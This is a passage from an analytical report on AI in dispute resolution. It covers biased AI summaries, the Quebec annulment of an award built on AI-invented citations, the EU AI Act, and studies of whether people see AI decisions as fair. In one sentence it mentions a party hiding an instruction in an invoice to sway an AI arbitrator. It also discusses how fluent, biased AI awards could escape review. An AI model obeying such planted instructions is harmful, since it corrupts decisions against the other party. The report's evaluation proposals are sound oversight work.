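Suppose the client files 60 WhatsApp messages, and in one of them the contractor offers $500 off for the delay. According to the summary, she "withheld $3,000 because of cracked tiles and delay". This is true, so a check for invented facts would miss the omission, but a magistrate who relies on the summary may never ask about the $500. The client may not mention it either. If the offer isn't on the list of disputed issues she reads, she could easily conclude that it doesn't matter.

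A summary can also change how strong a claim sounds. It might turn the contractor's "I think the client chose the tile" into "The client chose the tile," and the client's "The tiles cracked within a week" into "The client alleges that the tiles cracked." Translation can have the same effect. If the contractor's "I'll try to finish by Friday" becomes "I will finish by Friday" in Tamil, the client may build her case on a promise he never made.

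These errors might favour businesses, because a contractor who often appears before the tribunal knows to file a dated invoice and a one-page statement, while the client's best point may be somewhere in her screenshots. But a good summary could help the client more than the contractor, by picking out that point and stating it more clearly than she did.

### Asking the parties what is missing

The party that made an argument is usually best placed to notice that it is missing from a summary. Before the hearing, the court could send both parties the summary that the magistrate will use. Each party would mark any of its own points that are missing or weaker than in the original, and any of the other side's points that are stronger. The AAA already asks each side to correct a summary of its case, so it could start by analysing those corrections.

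Parties will sometimes object to a summary that is accurate but unwelcome, so a reviewer should check each mark against the file, ideally without knowing who made it. The evaluator then divides the confirmed omissions by the number of points each group made, because a party that makes more points can have more of them omitted. The results might look like this.

| Party | Points made | Points omitted | Omission rate |
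|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants with a lawyer | 1,200 | 48 | 4% |
| Claimants without a lawyer | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Respondents with a lawyer | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| Respondents without a lawyer | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| All claimants | 1,600 | 88 | 5.5% |
| All respondents | 1,200 | 102 | 8.5% |

Splitting the totals by whether people have a lawyer shows that the tool treats claimants and respondents alike but does worse with documents from people without one. More of those people are respondents, so the tool seems to favour claimants in the totals. Respondents still lose more of their points, but the developer now knows to improve how the tool handles disorganised files. In Singapore, where nobody has a lawyer, the evaluator could instead compare businesses that appear often with individuals who appear once, or people who file in English with those who need translation.

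Marks alone will miss some omissions, because people don't always notice them. If parties with lawyers notice 90 percent of omissions and the others notice half, true rates of 4 and 10 percent will look like 3.6 and 5 percent, and most of the gap will disappear. To correct for this, an independent lawyer can look for omissions in a sample of the same cases without seeing the parties' marks. Suppose the parties find 60, the lawyer finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The lawyer's list includes half of what the parties found, so if the two searches are independent, it should include about half of all omissions:

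60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together they found 80 omissions, so both missed about 20 more. The true number is probably higher, since both lists are likely to include the obvious omissions and leave out the subtle ones. The evaluator should make this estimate separately for parties with and without lawyers.

### Testing the effect on decisions

An omission does most harm when it changes the result. The evaluator could randomly assign magistrates to receive completed files with either the original summary or a corrected one, then compare their decisions. A third group with no summary would show whether even a flawed summary is better than having a busy magistrate read 60 messages without one.

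No court appears to have published a controlled evaluation of this kind in 2025 or 2026, and Liu and Li's experiment comes closest. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) surveys AI in the courts of Brazil, China and the United States. It mentions systems that can cut processing time by more than half, but that figure comes from a case study published by IBM and doesn't measure the quality of the decisions.

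Singapore could use its existing records to study how the summaries affect outcomes. For 83 days in late 2025, magistrates could use the summaries but parties could not. At 10,000 cases a year, about 2,300 would fall in that period. Comparing them with similar numbers of cases from before and after could reliably detect a change of about four percentage points in how often claimants receive money, if the records include settlements. The court should also compare individuals with businesses, because a tool that helps both equally might leave the overall rate unchanged. Other things may have changed between the periods, so this would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

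China has a better opportunity, because Shenzhen's system is due to spread to dozens more cities. If the courts chose at random which cities received it first, they could compare those cities with the ones still waiting on how long cases take to close, how many appeals succeed and how people without lawyers fare. They could also test the system against Faxin, the legal model that the Supreme People's Court introduced in November 2024 (Sprick, 2026, *AI for China's Courts*).

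## The award annulled in Quebec, and the EU's legal tests

The courts in Shenzhen and Singapore and the American Arbitration Association (AAA) rely on a human to answer for what an AI writes. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award signed by a human arbitrator who had used AI on his own initiative, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). The award contained legal sources that the AI had made up. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, this is the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated reasoning.

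### A claim for empty beds

Centre de Santé Osman provides residential care for adults under contract to a public health authority in Montreal. It signed two contracts in August 2019, but its first resident arrived much later. Osman asked for about C$1.2 million for the period in between, because it had officially made beds available. The authority refused in August 2021 and confirmed its refusal that November.

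The contracts incorporated a national agreement that ARIHQ, an association of care providers, had negotiated with Quebec's health ministry. The agreement gives a provider 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent one in August 2024, nearly three years after the refusal. The dispute then went to Michel Jeanniot, one of ten arbitrators on a list attached to the agreement. After a half-day hearing on whether the notice was too late, he dismissed the claim on 8 August 2025.

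Quebec law gives people three years to sue for breach of contract, and a contract may not change that period. Osman and ARIHQ argued that the 90-day rule did change it. Jeanniot disagreed, citing an article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand, three court judgments and an earlier arbitral award.

Nobody could find the article, and the other four sources did not exist. The reference numbers of the three judgments led to unrelated cases. The reference for the cited award resembled that of a real decision about a worker who missed a 30-day deadline. Jeanniot cited the award as an example of a deadline set by contract, but the deadline in the real decision was set by statute. These five were the only sources he relied on for his own reasoning. The other cases in his own award appeared only where he summarised the parties' arguments.

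### Why a legal error was not enough

Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the award was contrary to public policy because it enforced an unlawful deadline. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because a Quebec court cannot reconsider the merits of an award, even if the arbitrator has misread a mandatory rule. It can intervene on public policy grounds only if the outcome itself conflicts with fundamental principles.

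Sheehan found no such conflict. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a clause requiring a contractor to give notice of a claim within 120 days, reasoning that the three-year period starts only after proper notice. This real precedent supported much the same conclusion as the invented ones.

### Why delegation was enough

The second argument was that the arbitration had not followed the agreed procedure. Quebec's grounds for annulment do not mention AI, so Sheehan had to explain how using it could break that procedure. He reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because an arbitrator may discover while writing that a first impression was wrong. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their own opinion. They therefore cannot have another person or an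 AI draft their reasons.

A breach of procedure must also be significant. The court considers whether the breach undermined the integrity of the arbitration and how much it affected the award. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. Because the invented sources were central to the reasoning, a party could reasonably believe that checking them would have made the arbitrator reconsider.

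The health authority objected that no expert had shown that Jeanniot used AI. Sheehan did not think he needed expert evidence, because a civil case only requires showing that something is more likely than not, and the false references were strong evidence of AI use.

They are weaker evidence that the AI made the decision. Mayer Brown reports that Jeanniot gave Global Arbitration Review a different account, saying that he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, which he did not check. If so, he was careless, but he had decided the case before the AI contributed anything. The finished award would look the same either way, but saved drafts could show whether his account is true. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a record of how they use AI.

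Even on Jeanniot's account, the invented sources may have done harm. An arbitrator who looks for authorities and finds none has a reason to reconsider, but the invented sources removed that reason by making his conclusion look well supported. Liu and Li feared a similar effect in courts, where AI-written reasons could reinforce a judge's first impression.

It is also debatable whether the false citations affected the result. If Jeanniot had checked his sources, he might have found the genuine precedent and reached the same decision. The law firm Gowling WLG reads the judgment as allowing a court to uphold an award if the breach could not reasonably have affected the outcome. English courts require proof of "substantial injustice", and Mayer Brown thinks a challenge there could fail if the result would have been the same without the false citations.

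### What the court did not forbid

Sheehan did not prohibit arbitrators from using AI, and he saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool. He accepted that arbitrators may use research assistants and clerks, and may get help with translation and citations, provided they remain responsible for the reasons. He also said an award might survive despite false references or AI drafting if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue.

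Some of his general remarks about AI are less convincing. He wrote that computer programs follow a programmed logic towards a predetermined result and are therefore too rigid for decisions that require discretion. This describes LLMs poorly, because they can answer the same legal question differently from one run to the next. He also wrote that information given to an AI tool enters its database and may reach other users, which is true of some tools but not all.

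The judgment gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. Osman therefore won a second hearing but no money, and the new arbitrator could dismiss the claim for the same reason. The published commentaries on the case mention no appeal.

### The American case that never reached the question

John LaPaglia bought computer games on Steam, Valve's online store. He claimed that Valve had broken competition law and made him overpay by about $3,267. An AAA arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard the claim together with those of 22 other customers. He ruled for Valve in January 2025, ten months before the AAA opened its AI system to disputes.

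LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to annul the award. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (Morrow, 2025), his lawyer argued that Saydah had combined the claims without consent, refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and outsourced his role to AI. The evidence for the last allegation was circumstantial.

- During a break, Saydah said he had used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club.
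- He wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos. He issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, over Christmas and New Year, although the hearing had lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript.
- The award contained facts that neither side had presented, such as a remark that the gaming platform Roblox had succeeded with horror elements.
- A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the Roblox passage, and it replied that the style suggested an AI.

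The first two points show that Saydah knew how to use ChatGPT and was in a hurry. ChatGPT's opinion adds little, because nobody knows how often it is wrong about such passages. Even a flag from a fairly good detector would be weak evidence if few arbitrators let AI draft their awards. Suppose 50 of 1,000 awards are AI-drafted, and the detector flags 80 percent of these and 10 percent of the rest. It will flag 40 AI-drafted awards and 95 human-drafted ones, so a flagged award has about a 30 percent chance of being AI-drafted.

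Invented citations are better evidence because people rarely produce them by accident. If they appear in 10 percent of the AI-drafted awards and 0.1 percent of the others, about five AI-drafted awards and one human-drafted award would contain them. An award with an invented citation would then have about an 84 percent chance of being AI-drafted. These rates are illustrative, but they show why Osman and ARIHQ had a much stronger case than LaPaglia.

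The Roblox remark doesn't prove much either. LaPaglia's lawyer called it untrue, saying Roblox is a children's game without horror, but the platform hosts many horror games made by its users. The better complaint is that the parties had no chance to respond to a fact neither had raised, which would be a fault even if Saydah had found it with a search engine.

Valve replied that the ChatGPT query was the only purported evidence. It added that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned the lawyer who represented LaPaglia in the arbitration, for filing a brief with AI-invented citations. Valve also pointed out that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, called the AI claim "iffy" and traced the quotation to what appears to be an annotation in an old printed volume.

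In *LaPaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition on 9 December for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on that claim. A federal court can hear such a petition only if it raises a question of federal law, or if the parties are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The Federal Arbitration Act does not itself give federal courts jurisdiction, and the judge could not base jurisdiction on the underlying competition claim. The arbitrator had awarded LaPaglia zero dollars. According to Valve, a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award in June.

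The client with the $3,000 invoice would face the same obstacle. She could try a state court, but a lawyer might easily cost her more than the invoice.

### Grounds that could reach AI

Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act lets a court annul an award for corruption or fraud, for an arbitrator's evident partiality, for misconduct such as refusing to hear relevant evidence, or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers. Article V of the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty on enforcing awards made in other countries, lists the grounds on which a court may refuse enforcement. After a refusal the award still exists, but the winner can't collect through that court.

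The table shows which grounds might apply to different uses of AI. Courts have tested few of these possibilities.

| What happened | Federal Arbitration Act | New York Convention |
|---|---|---|
| AI decided a dispute that the parties gave to a named person | Arbitrator exceeded their powers | Tribunal or procedure differed from the agreement |
| The award relies on facts that the AI added and the parties never saw | Misconduct that harmed a party's rights | A party could not present its case |
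| AI invented the legal sources | Exceeding powers, if this shows delegation | Departure from the agreed procedure, if this shows delegation |
| The arbitrator hid a financial tie to the winner | Evident partiality | Departure from the agreed procedure, or public policy |
| AI misread the contract | Normally none | Normally none |
| AI favours contractors in hundreds of similar disputes | Possibly evident partiality, if a party can prove it | Possibly public policy, if a party can prove it |

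Courts elsewhere may find the judgment useful because the Quebec ground closely matches grounds in both Article V and UNCITRAL's Model Law, as Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* points out. Most courts that apply Article V also require a serious defect or a link between the defect and the award. American courts may be harder to persuade. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor David Horton doubts that a hallucinated citation alone "would be enough" to annul an award.

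### When the parties agree to AI

Jeanniot's award was annulled because the parties had chosen him, not an AI, to decide their dispute. If they had agreed to let an AI decide, delegation would have been part of the procedure. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* concludes that a party to such an agreement will have very little room to challenge the award later. Consent therefore removes the only argument that succeeded in Quebec, but it does not make the AI more accurate or impartial.

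The law may limit what parties can agree to. Article 1450 of France's Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator, Mayer Brown notes. The law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that enforcement in the United States is questionable if no human signs off on the award.

California has gone further with Senate Bill 574, which the governor approved in autumn 2026 and which forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*). Arbitrators must also tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record. This requirement would cover facts like the Roblox remark if an AI had supplied them.

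The law firm Reed Smith (2026) thought an earlier version of the bill would bar the AAA's AI Arbitrator from arbitrations based in California. The AI analyses the issues and proposes an outcome, which looks very much like part of a decision-making process, though the AAA can reply that its human arbitrators make every decision. Horton also warned, before the bill passed, that a categorical state ban might conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which overrides state rules that interfere with arbitration.

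### What a judge cannot see in one award

Court review depends on someone noticing a fault and paying to challenge it. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 awards in invoice disputes, and 20 of them contain invented sources. If half the losing parties in those 20 cases check the sources, and one in five of those who find a fake goes to court, judges will see two of the 20 flawed awards.

Suppose the same AI also wrongly finds for the contractor in 50 other disputes, but with genuine citations and fluent reasons. Each client sees one plausible award and has nothing to show a judge. Even if a client suspects bias, the evidence is in the other 49 awards, which are usually private. A swap test on a few hundred files could reveal the bias, but a court reviewing one client's award would not run one.

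Better citation tools could make this problem harder to notice. If Jeanniot's tool had returned five genuine cases, probably nobody would have questioned how he wrote the award, even if he had delegated all of it. As AI improves, annulments might therefore become rarer even if arbitrators do no more of their own thinking. A vendor's record of no annulled awards is weak evidence that its decisions are right or impartial.

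### Duties before use under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on vendors before anyone relies on their systems. It places heavy requirements on uses it classes as high-risk, many of them listed in Annex III. Point 8(a) of that annex covers AI intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. It also covers AI intended for use "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution".

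Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, says that this applies when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An arbitral award clearly has such effects, and a mediated settlement usually does too. But a purely facilitative AI mediator may fall outside the category, because it only helps the parties talk and does not apply the law to their dispute. The recital adds that AI may support judges' decision-making but must not replace it.

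Three of the requirements bear directly on the properties that an evaluator would test.

- Data: under Article 10, training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the vendor must examine them for certain biases. A vendor whose system learned from past awards would have a reason to check who had won them. But the article focuses on biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. A tendency to favour contractors over clients may not obviously qualify.
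- Human oversight: Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override its output. It does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so planting errors in drafts would still be worthwhile.
- Accuracy and robustness: Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both, and the vendor must state its accuracy measures in the instructions. The Act sets no pass mark for an AI arbitrator. It requires protection against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses, which could include a party who hides an instruction in an invoice. A party who wins because a better AI wrote its brief is much harder to fit under that rule.

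Vendors of systems under point 8 normally check their own compliance. This is a weakness because the choice of test matters. A vendor could report how often its system agrees with past awards, but not what happens when the parties swap names. The Act does require technical documentation and automatic logs, which would make a later independent audit easier.

Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that have legal effects for them. This right could have helped Osman learn how the arbitrator used the AI tool, if European law had applied. But the explanation would not reveal a bias that the system's own explanations leave out, as GPT-4o's did in the war crimes experiment.

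### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence the decision. It lists four kinds of task that qualify.

- A narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
- Improving the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing the language of a draft.
- Detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless there is proper human review.
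- Preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing a file or translating the initial documents.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A vendor that relies on it must document why.

These categories are sensible, but a task that looks minor can still change a result, as a flawed translation or summary might in Singapore's tribunals. A vendor could test whether its tool materially influences decisions with the randomised comparison suggested for those summaries.

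Jeanniot's account is hard to classify under the second category. He said he finished the award and then asked an AI to strengthen it with authorities, which a vendor might describe as improving completed human work. But finding legal authorities probably counts as legal research, which point 8(a) names, and goes well beyond polishing the prose. The example also shows that an award can be annulled even if the arbitrator uses AI only at the end.

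### Does the Act cover private arbitration?

On the broad reading, point 8(a) covers arbitration. Arbitration is the best-known form of alternative dispute resolution, an award binds the parties, and the point contains no exception for private proceedings. A biased system can also do as much harm in arbitration as in court, and possibly more, since the loser has fewer ways to correct it.

The narrow reading starts from the recital's reference to alternative dispute resolution "bodies". In EU consumer law, similar language describes organisations that handle consumer complaints under public supervision. An arbitrator whom two companies appoint for one dispute is not obviously such a body. Point 8 also appears under the heading of the administration of justice, and private arbitrators do not exercise the state's judicial power.

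The broad reading seems stronger, because a recital can help interpret the text but cannot remove something the text includes. The case for it is strongest when an institution offers an AI system to its customers, as the AAA does, and weakest when a single arbitrator consults a general chatbot. The high-risk category depends on the vendor's intended use, and the vendor of a general chatbot may not intend it for deciding disputes. However, Article 25 can transfer the vendor's duties to someone who repurposes a general system for a high-risk use. An arbitrator who did this regularly might take on duties that would be hard for any individual to fulfil.

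An institution outside Europe may also be covered, because the Act can apply to foreign vendors and users when people use the system's output in the EU. That might include an award against a company there. Until a court rules on these questions, an institution would be wise to prepare for the broad reading.

### When the high-risk rules apply

Under the original Act, the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards and other support were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to fix the date at 2 December 2027. That is the date to plan for, but the agreement does not change the law until the Parliament and the Council formally adopt it, so a vendor should confirm the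 date in the Act's current consolidated text.

The Act generally applies its high-risk rules to systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. It is unclear how this applies to an AI arbitrator that is updated often, since a new underlying model could change its decisions while its screens and procedures stay the same. Rerunning the same test files after each update would show how much its decisions have changed.

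### Consumer disputes and professional guidelines

The EU has also revised its directive on consumer dispute resolution, which covers out-of-court complaints by consumers against traders. Under the revised rules, a party to an automated procedure can ask for a human to review the outcome. This is a weaker safeguard than human review of every decision because it helps only those who ask, and people who distrust the result or know their rights are more likely to ask. A complaints body could have reviewers check the challenged decisions and a random sample of the others. If they would change 10 percent of the challenged decisions and 9 percent of the rest, most of the wrong decisions are probably going uncorrected.

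Professional guidelines apply sooner and to more arbitrators, but they usually bind the parties only if the parties adopt them. Under the AI guideline of the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a London professional body, arbitrators "should not relinquish their decision-making powers to AI" (quoted in Arbitration Matters), though they may use it to process information more accurately and efficiently. They should avoid delegating legal research, legal analysis or the interpretation of facts to it if this could influence their decisions.

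Read literally, that condition rules out most of the ways AI could help an arbitrator, since research is pointless if it can't influence a decision. The AAA's guidance is easier to follow. According to Bloomberg Government, it requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgment, check the AI's output against trusted sources and disclose which tools they use. An auditor could verify the disclosure and repeat the source checks. Independent judgment is harder to verify unless the arbitrator records a provisional view before seeing the AI's answer.

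## Whether parties accept an AI decision as fair

Even if no court would annul an award, a party who thinks it is unfair may refuse to pay it or avoid the forum in future. Researchers have therefore asked people how fair they find decisions made by AI. The answers help to predict whether people will use and obey an AI arbitrator, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it treats people fairly.

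### Robot judges before ChatGPT

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments from 2020 and 2021, before today's LLMs. In the first, 1,710 Americans each read a short story in which a legal decision goes against a man named John Smith. In one story, he buys a $2,500 camera online, finds what he believes is a smudge on the lens, and goes to arbitration for a refund. In the others, he asks for bail on a drug charge or for a lighter sentence for manslaughter.

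The stories also varied at random in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was understandable. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. An understandable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor mattered. The stories described the human and the algorithm as equally competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

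The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing and an understandable decision each raised the ratings by about 0.3 points. In the second experiment, 5,086 people received the bail story. The gap between the algorithm and the human was larger, at 0.58 points, and the other two features had almost the same effects as before. The table shows approximate averages for the second experiment, calculated from the reported effects. They assume that a hearing helps equally whether or not the decision is understandable.

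| Procedure | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing, decision hard to understand | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Hearing only | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Understandable decision only | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Both | 5.1 | 4.4 |

An AI that offered both scored the same as a human who offered neither. This comparison is realistic for many small disputes, because a human arbitrator who decides on documents alone gives no hearing. But the AI scored 0.7 points lower than a human who offered both.

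Chen and colleagues found no discernible difference between the benefit of a hearing before a human and before an AI, but their data don't rule one out. A hearing raised the human's ratings by 0.47 points in the first experiment and 0.36 in the second, and the AI's by 0.13 and 0.23. The gap between human and AI isn't significant in either experiment, but combining the two gives a gap of 0.17 points, which is borderline significant (p ≈ .05). People may well benefit less from a hearing before an AI, though they still seem to benefit somewhat.

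Ratings depended more on the story than on whether a human or an AI decided the case. In the refund story, the human arbitrator averaged 3.6 and the AI 3.2. In the bail story, even the AI averaged 4.2. Readers may have felt that John deserved his money back, or they may have disliked the purchase terms that forced him into arbitration. Either way, a company that replaces human arbitrators with AI should not assume that its customers object mainly to the AI.

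### Why the algorithm scored lower

Participants also said how accurate and thorough they thought the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to make his case. A statistical analysis of the second experiment attributes 29 percent of the fairness gap to beliefs about accuracy, 27 percent to beliefs about thoroughness, 12 percent to beliefs about understanding, and 2 percent to beliefs about John's chance to make his case. If that is right, the gap should shrink as people come to see AI as accurate, which they have far more reason to do now than in 2021.

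The percentages are less certain than the gap itself. Participants rated fairness before answering the other questions, so someone who had just called the algorithm unfair may have rated it less accurate to be consistent. The analysis also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both sets of answers, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge they cannot verify.

Research on hiring and promotion supports the same conclusion, however. In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), Newman, Fast and Harmon found that people thought an algorithm's decisions about employees were less fair than identical decisions by a human, and based on less accurate information. People worried that the algorithm would ignore anything it could not quantify. An LLM may ease that worry, since it can discuss the client's emails and photographs when explaining its decision.

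### Winners, losers and the same result

People who win tend to rate any procedure more highly. This can distort a comparison between a human arbitrator and an AI if one finds for claimants more often than the other. Suppose each decides 100 claims brought by consumers, who then rate the procedure from 1 to 7.

| | Human arbitrator | AI arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers who won | 50 people, average 6.0 | 70 people, average 5.5 |
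| Consumers who lost | 50 people, average 3.0 | 30 people, average 2.5 |
| All consumers | 4.5 | 4.6 |

Both winners and losers think the AI is less fair than the human, but the AI scores higher overall because more consumers won with it. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by making John lose in every version. A forum also needs acceptance most from losers, since winners rarely refuse to comply. However, the results may not apply to winners. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's 1996 review of research on procedural fairness found that procedure generally affects people's reactions more when the result is bad for them, so a hearing might matter less to someone who wins.

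The participants also lost nothing themselves when John lost. Someone reading about a stranger's camera can judge the procedure calmly, but the client who has just lost $3,000 may blame whatever she can, including the AI. Or she may care so much about the money that she hardly cares what type of arbitrator decided the case. An imagined case cannot show which reaction is more common.

The sellers in Hale and Gratch's mediation experiment had money at stake, but they learned which participants had been AI only afterwards, so their choices don't show whether people would accept a mediator they knew was an AI. The slow start of the AAA's AI Arbitrator is a sign of real reluctance, but it is hard to interpret because parties in a dispute may fail to agree on any new procedure.

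A forum could run a better test without deceiving anyone. With the parties' consent, a human arbitrator and an AI would both decide each dispute. Whenever they reached the same result, the forum would issue one of the two awards, chosen at random, and tell the parties whether the human or the AI wrote it. Any difference in the losers' ratings would come from the arbitrator and the reasons, not the result. The forum could also record how many losers paid on time, which matters more than a rating. The test would leave out disputes on which the two disagreed, where losers are probably hardest to convince.

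A cheaper option is to ask the parties how fair the procedure has been after they have filed everything but before they know who won. This prevents the result from influencing their answers, but it also means they can't yet judge the reasons for the decision.

### What people think of LLMs

Later experiments suggest that part of the problem is knowing that the text came from an AI. In *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues ran three experiments with 288 people in total, using legal advice written by lawyers and by an LLM. People who did not know the source were more willing to act on the LLM's advice, while those who knew it were about equally willing to follow either. In Tan and colleagues' blind comparison of mediators' messages, evaluators also preferred GPT-4o's wording to the humans'. *Roles AI Is Playing in Dispute Resolution* (2026) counts high ratings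 like these among the technology's exciting capabilities.

Advice is easier to accept than a ruling, because people can ignore it. Still, these results are compatible with the robot judge experiments. The stories about John gave participants no reasons to read, so they had to rely on what they already thought of algorithms. The client in the invoice dispute would see both the label and the reasons. To separate their effects, an evaluator could show people awards written by humans and by an LLM, and randomly label each as human or AI.

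Adding a human reviewer can make AI more acceptable without making it more accurate. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people chose between an algorithm's prediction and an equally accurate person's. They chose the algorithm more often when they could adjust its predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. An arbitrator who reviews an AI's draft has more expertise than these participants, but a forum that adds a reviewer to reassure its customers should still check whether the awards improve.

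Ratings also leave out price and speed. A client might rate a human arbitrator higher and still choose an AI that costs $100 instead of $1,500. A conjoint experiment can measure such trade-offs by randomly varying several features of an option and recording what people choose. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) uses this method to study hiring, and its question matters just as much for arbitration. A more accurate AI could reasonably offer a shorter hearing if parties want one only because it prevents mistakes, but greater accuracy will not make up for taking the hearing away if they also want it for its own sake.

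### Does using AI create trust?

In September 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and Jus Mundi, a legal research company, published a survey of arbitration professionals. The AAA reports that those who regularly use AI have "significantly greater trust in the technology" than those who do not. Its headline, that trust "grows with experience", suggests that using AI makes people trust it.

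Comparing users with non-users cannot show whether using AI increases trust in it, because people who already trust AI are more likely to start using it. Suppose 100 arbitrators trust AI and 100 do not. Sixty of those who trust it and 20 of those who do not become regular users, and nobody changes their mind. Then 75 percent of users trust AI, compared with 33 percent of non-users, although using it had no effect on trust. People who try AI and are disappointed will also tend to stop, which makes the remaining users look more satisfied.

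Some evidence suggests that distrust of AI precedes use. In a survey by the National Academy of Arbitrators (2025), 36 percent gave scepticism about AI's benefits as an obstacle to using it. Greater use does not always reassure people. According to LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, 94 percent of the 543 British legal professionals in its mid-2026 survey had adopted AI, but regular use had "done little to ease concerns" about inaccurate output.

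Each of these companies has drawn a conclusion that suits its business, though that doesn't make its figures wrong. The AAA sells an AI arbitrator, and slides it presented at UNCITRAL list attracting new users among the benefits of AI. Jus Mundi sells an AI tool, which its vice-president Vagenheim (2025) promotes in *Twenty Leading Arbitration Experts Put Jus AI to the Test*. The conclusion that trust grows with experience suits sellers of such tools, because it implies that hesitant customers only need to try the product. LexisNexis sells access to legal sources, and it reports that 81 percent of lawyers feel more comfortable with AI that draws on such sources.

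To find out whether experience creates trust, the AAA could offer its system to 400 arbitrators who have never used AI, give half of them access now and the other half in six months, and measure everyone's trust before and after. It should also plant errors in some of the AI's drafts. If trust rises equally among arbitrators who received good drafts and bad ones, experience is making them more comfortable with the system but no better at judging it. The survey also asked professionals about AI in general. A lawyer who trusts AI to find cases may not want it to decide one, and a client may have no experience with AI for either task.

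### Is a persuasive opinion enough?

Some people think acceptance is most of what matters. Arbitrators get their authority from the parties' agreement, so if both sides regard a procedure as fair and obey the result, it is hard to say who has a complaint. Chen and colleagues give acceptance less weight. They think the public's sense of fairness matters in itself and because people are more likely to obey the law when they see it as fair, but they do not treat the gap in perceived fairness as a decisive reason to keep human judges.

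In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a more demanding standard for accepting an AI judge. He would judge an AI by its results and ignore how it reached them. In his test, the AI and perhaps ten average human judges would write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts would evaluate how persuasive each opinion is without knowing who wrote it. An AI that did at least as well as the average human would be good enough, because it would be replacing an ordinary judge rather than an ideal one.

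Volokh argues that persuasion is a sensible standard because experts who are persuaded by an opinion have concluded that its result is correct. Human judges could also fail to meet this standard. It is much better than asking the public about fairness, since experts can recognise a bad legal argument and a blind comparison removes the effect of knowing whether a human or an AI wrote the opinion.

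The weakness of testing an AI by whether experts agree with its opinions is that a good enough writer can persuade people of either result. Suppose an AI writes two opinions on each of 100 close disputes, one for the contractor and one for the client, and each expert reads only one of them. If 80 percent of the experts agree with the contractor's opinions and 78 percent with the client's, the AI writes very well, but the agreement is almost no evidence of who should have won. An AI that chose the contractor every time could still pass. This is a practical concern because in Suttle and Lillis's experiments, the better AI advocate won more often whichever side it argued for.

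The fix is to show the experts the best opinion for each side. Volokh's design would already produce these opinions, because its AI judge constructs arguments for every possible result and chooses the most persuasive. An evaluator would still need a swap test, because experts who read one case at a time cannot see whether the AI resolves close cases differently for different kinds of people.

Volokh would let an AI move from drafting opinions to deciding cases once its drafts consistently persuade judges to adopt them. Adoption is weaker evidence than the blind test, since judges may adopt a draft out of habit or deference. Volokh also limits his persuasion standard to questions of law and its application, and says that fact-finding needs a different test. The invoice dispute depends mainly on who chose the tiles and why they cracked, so passing the persuasion test would not show how well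 an AI would handle it.

### Predicting a judgment and making one

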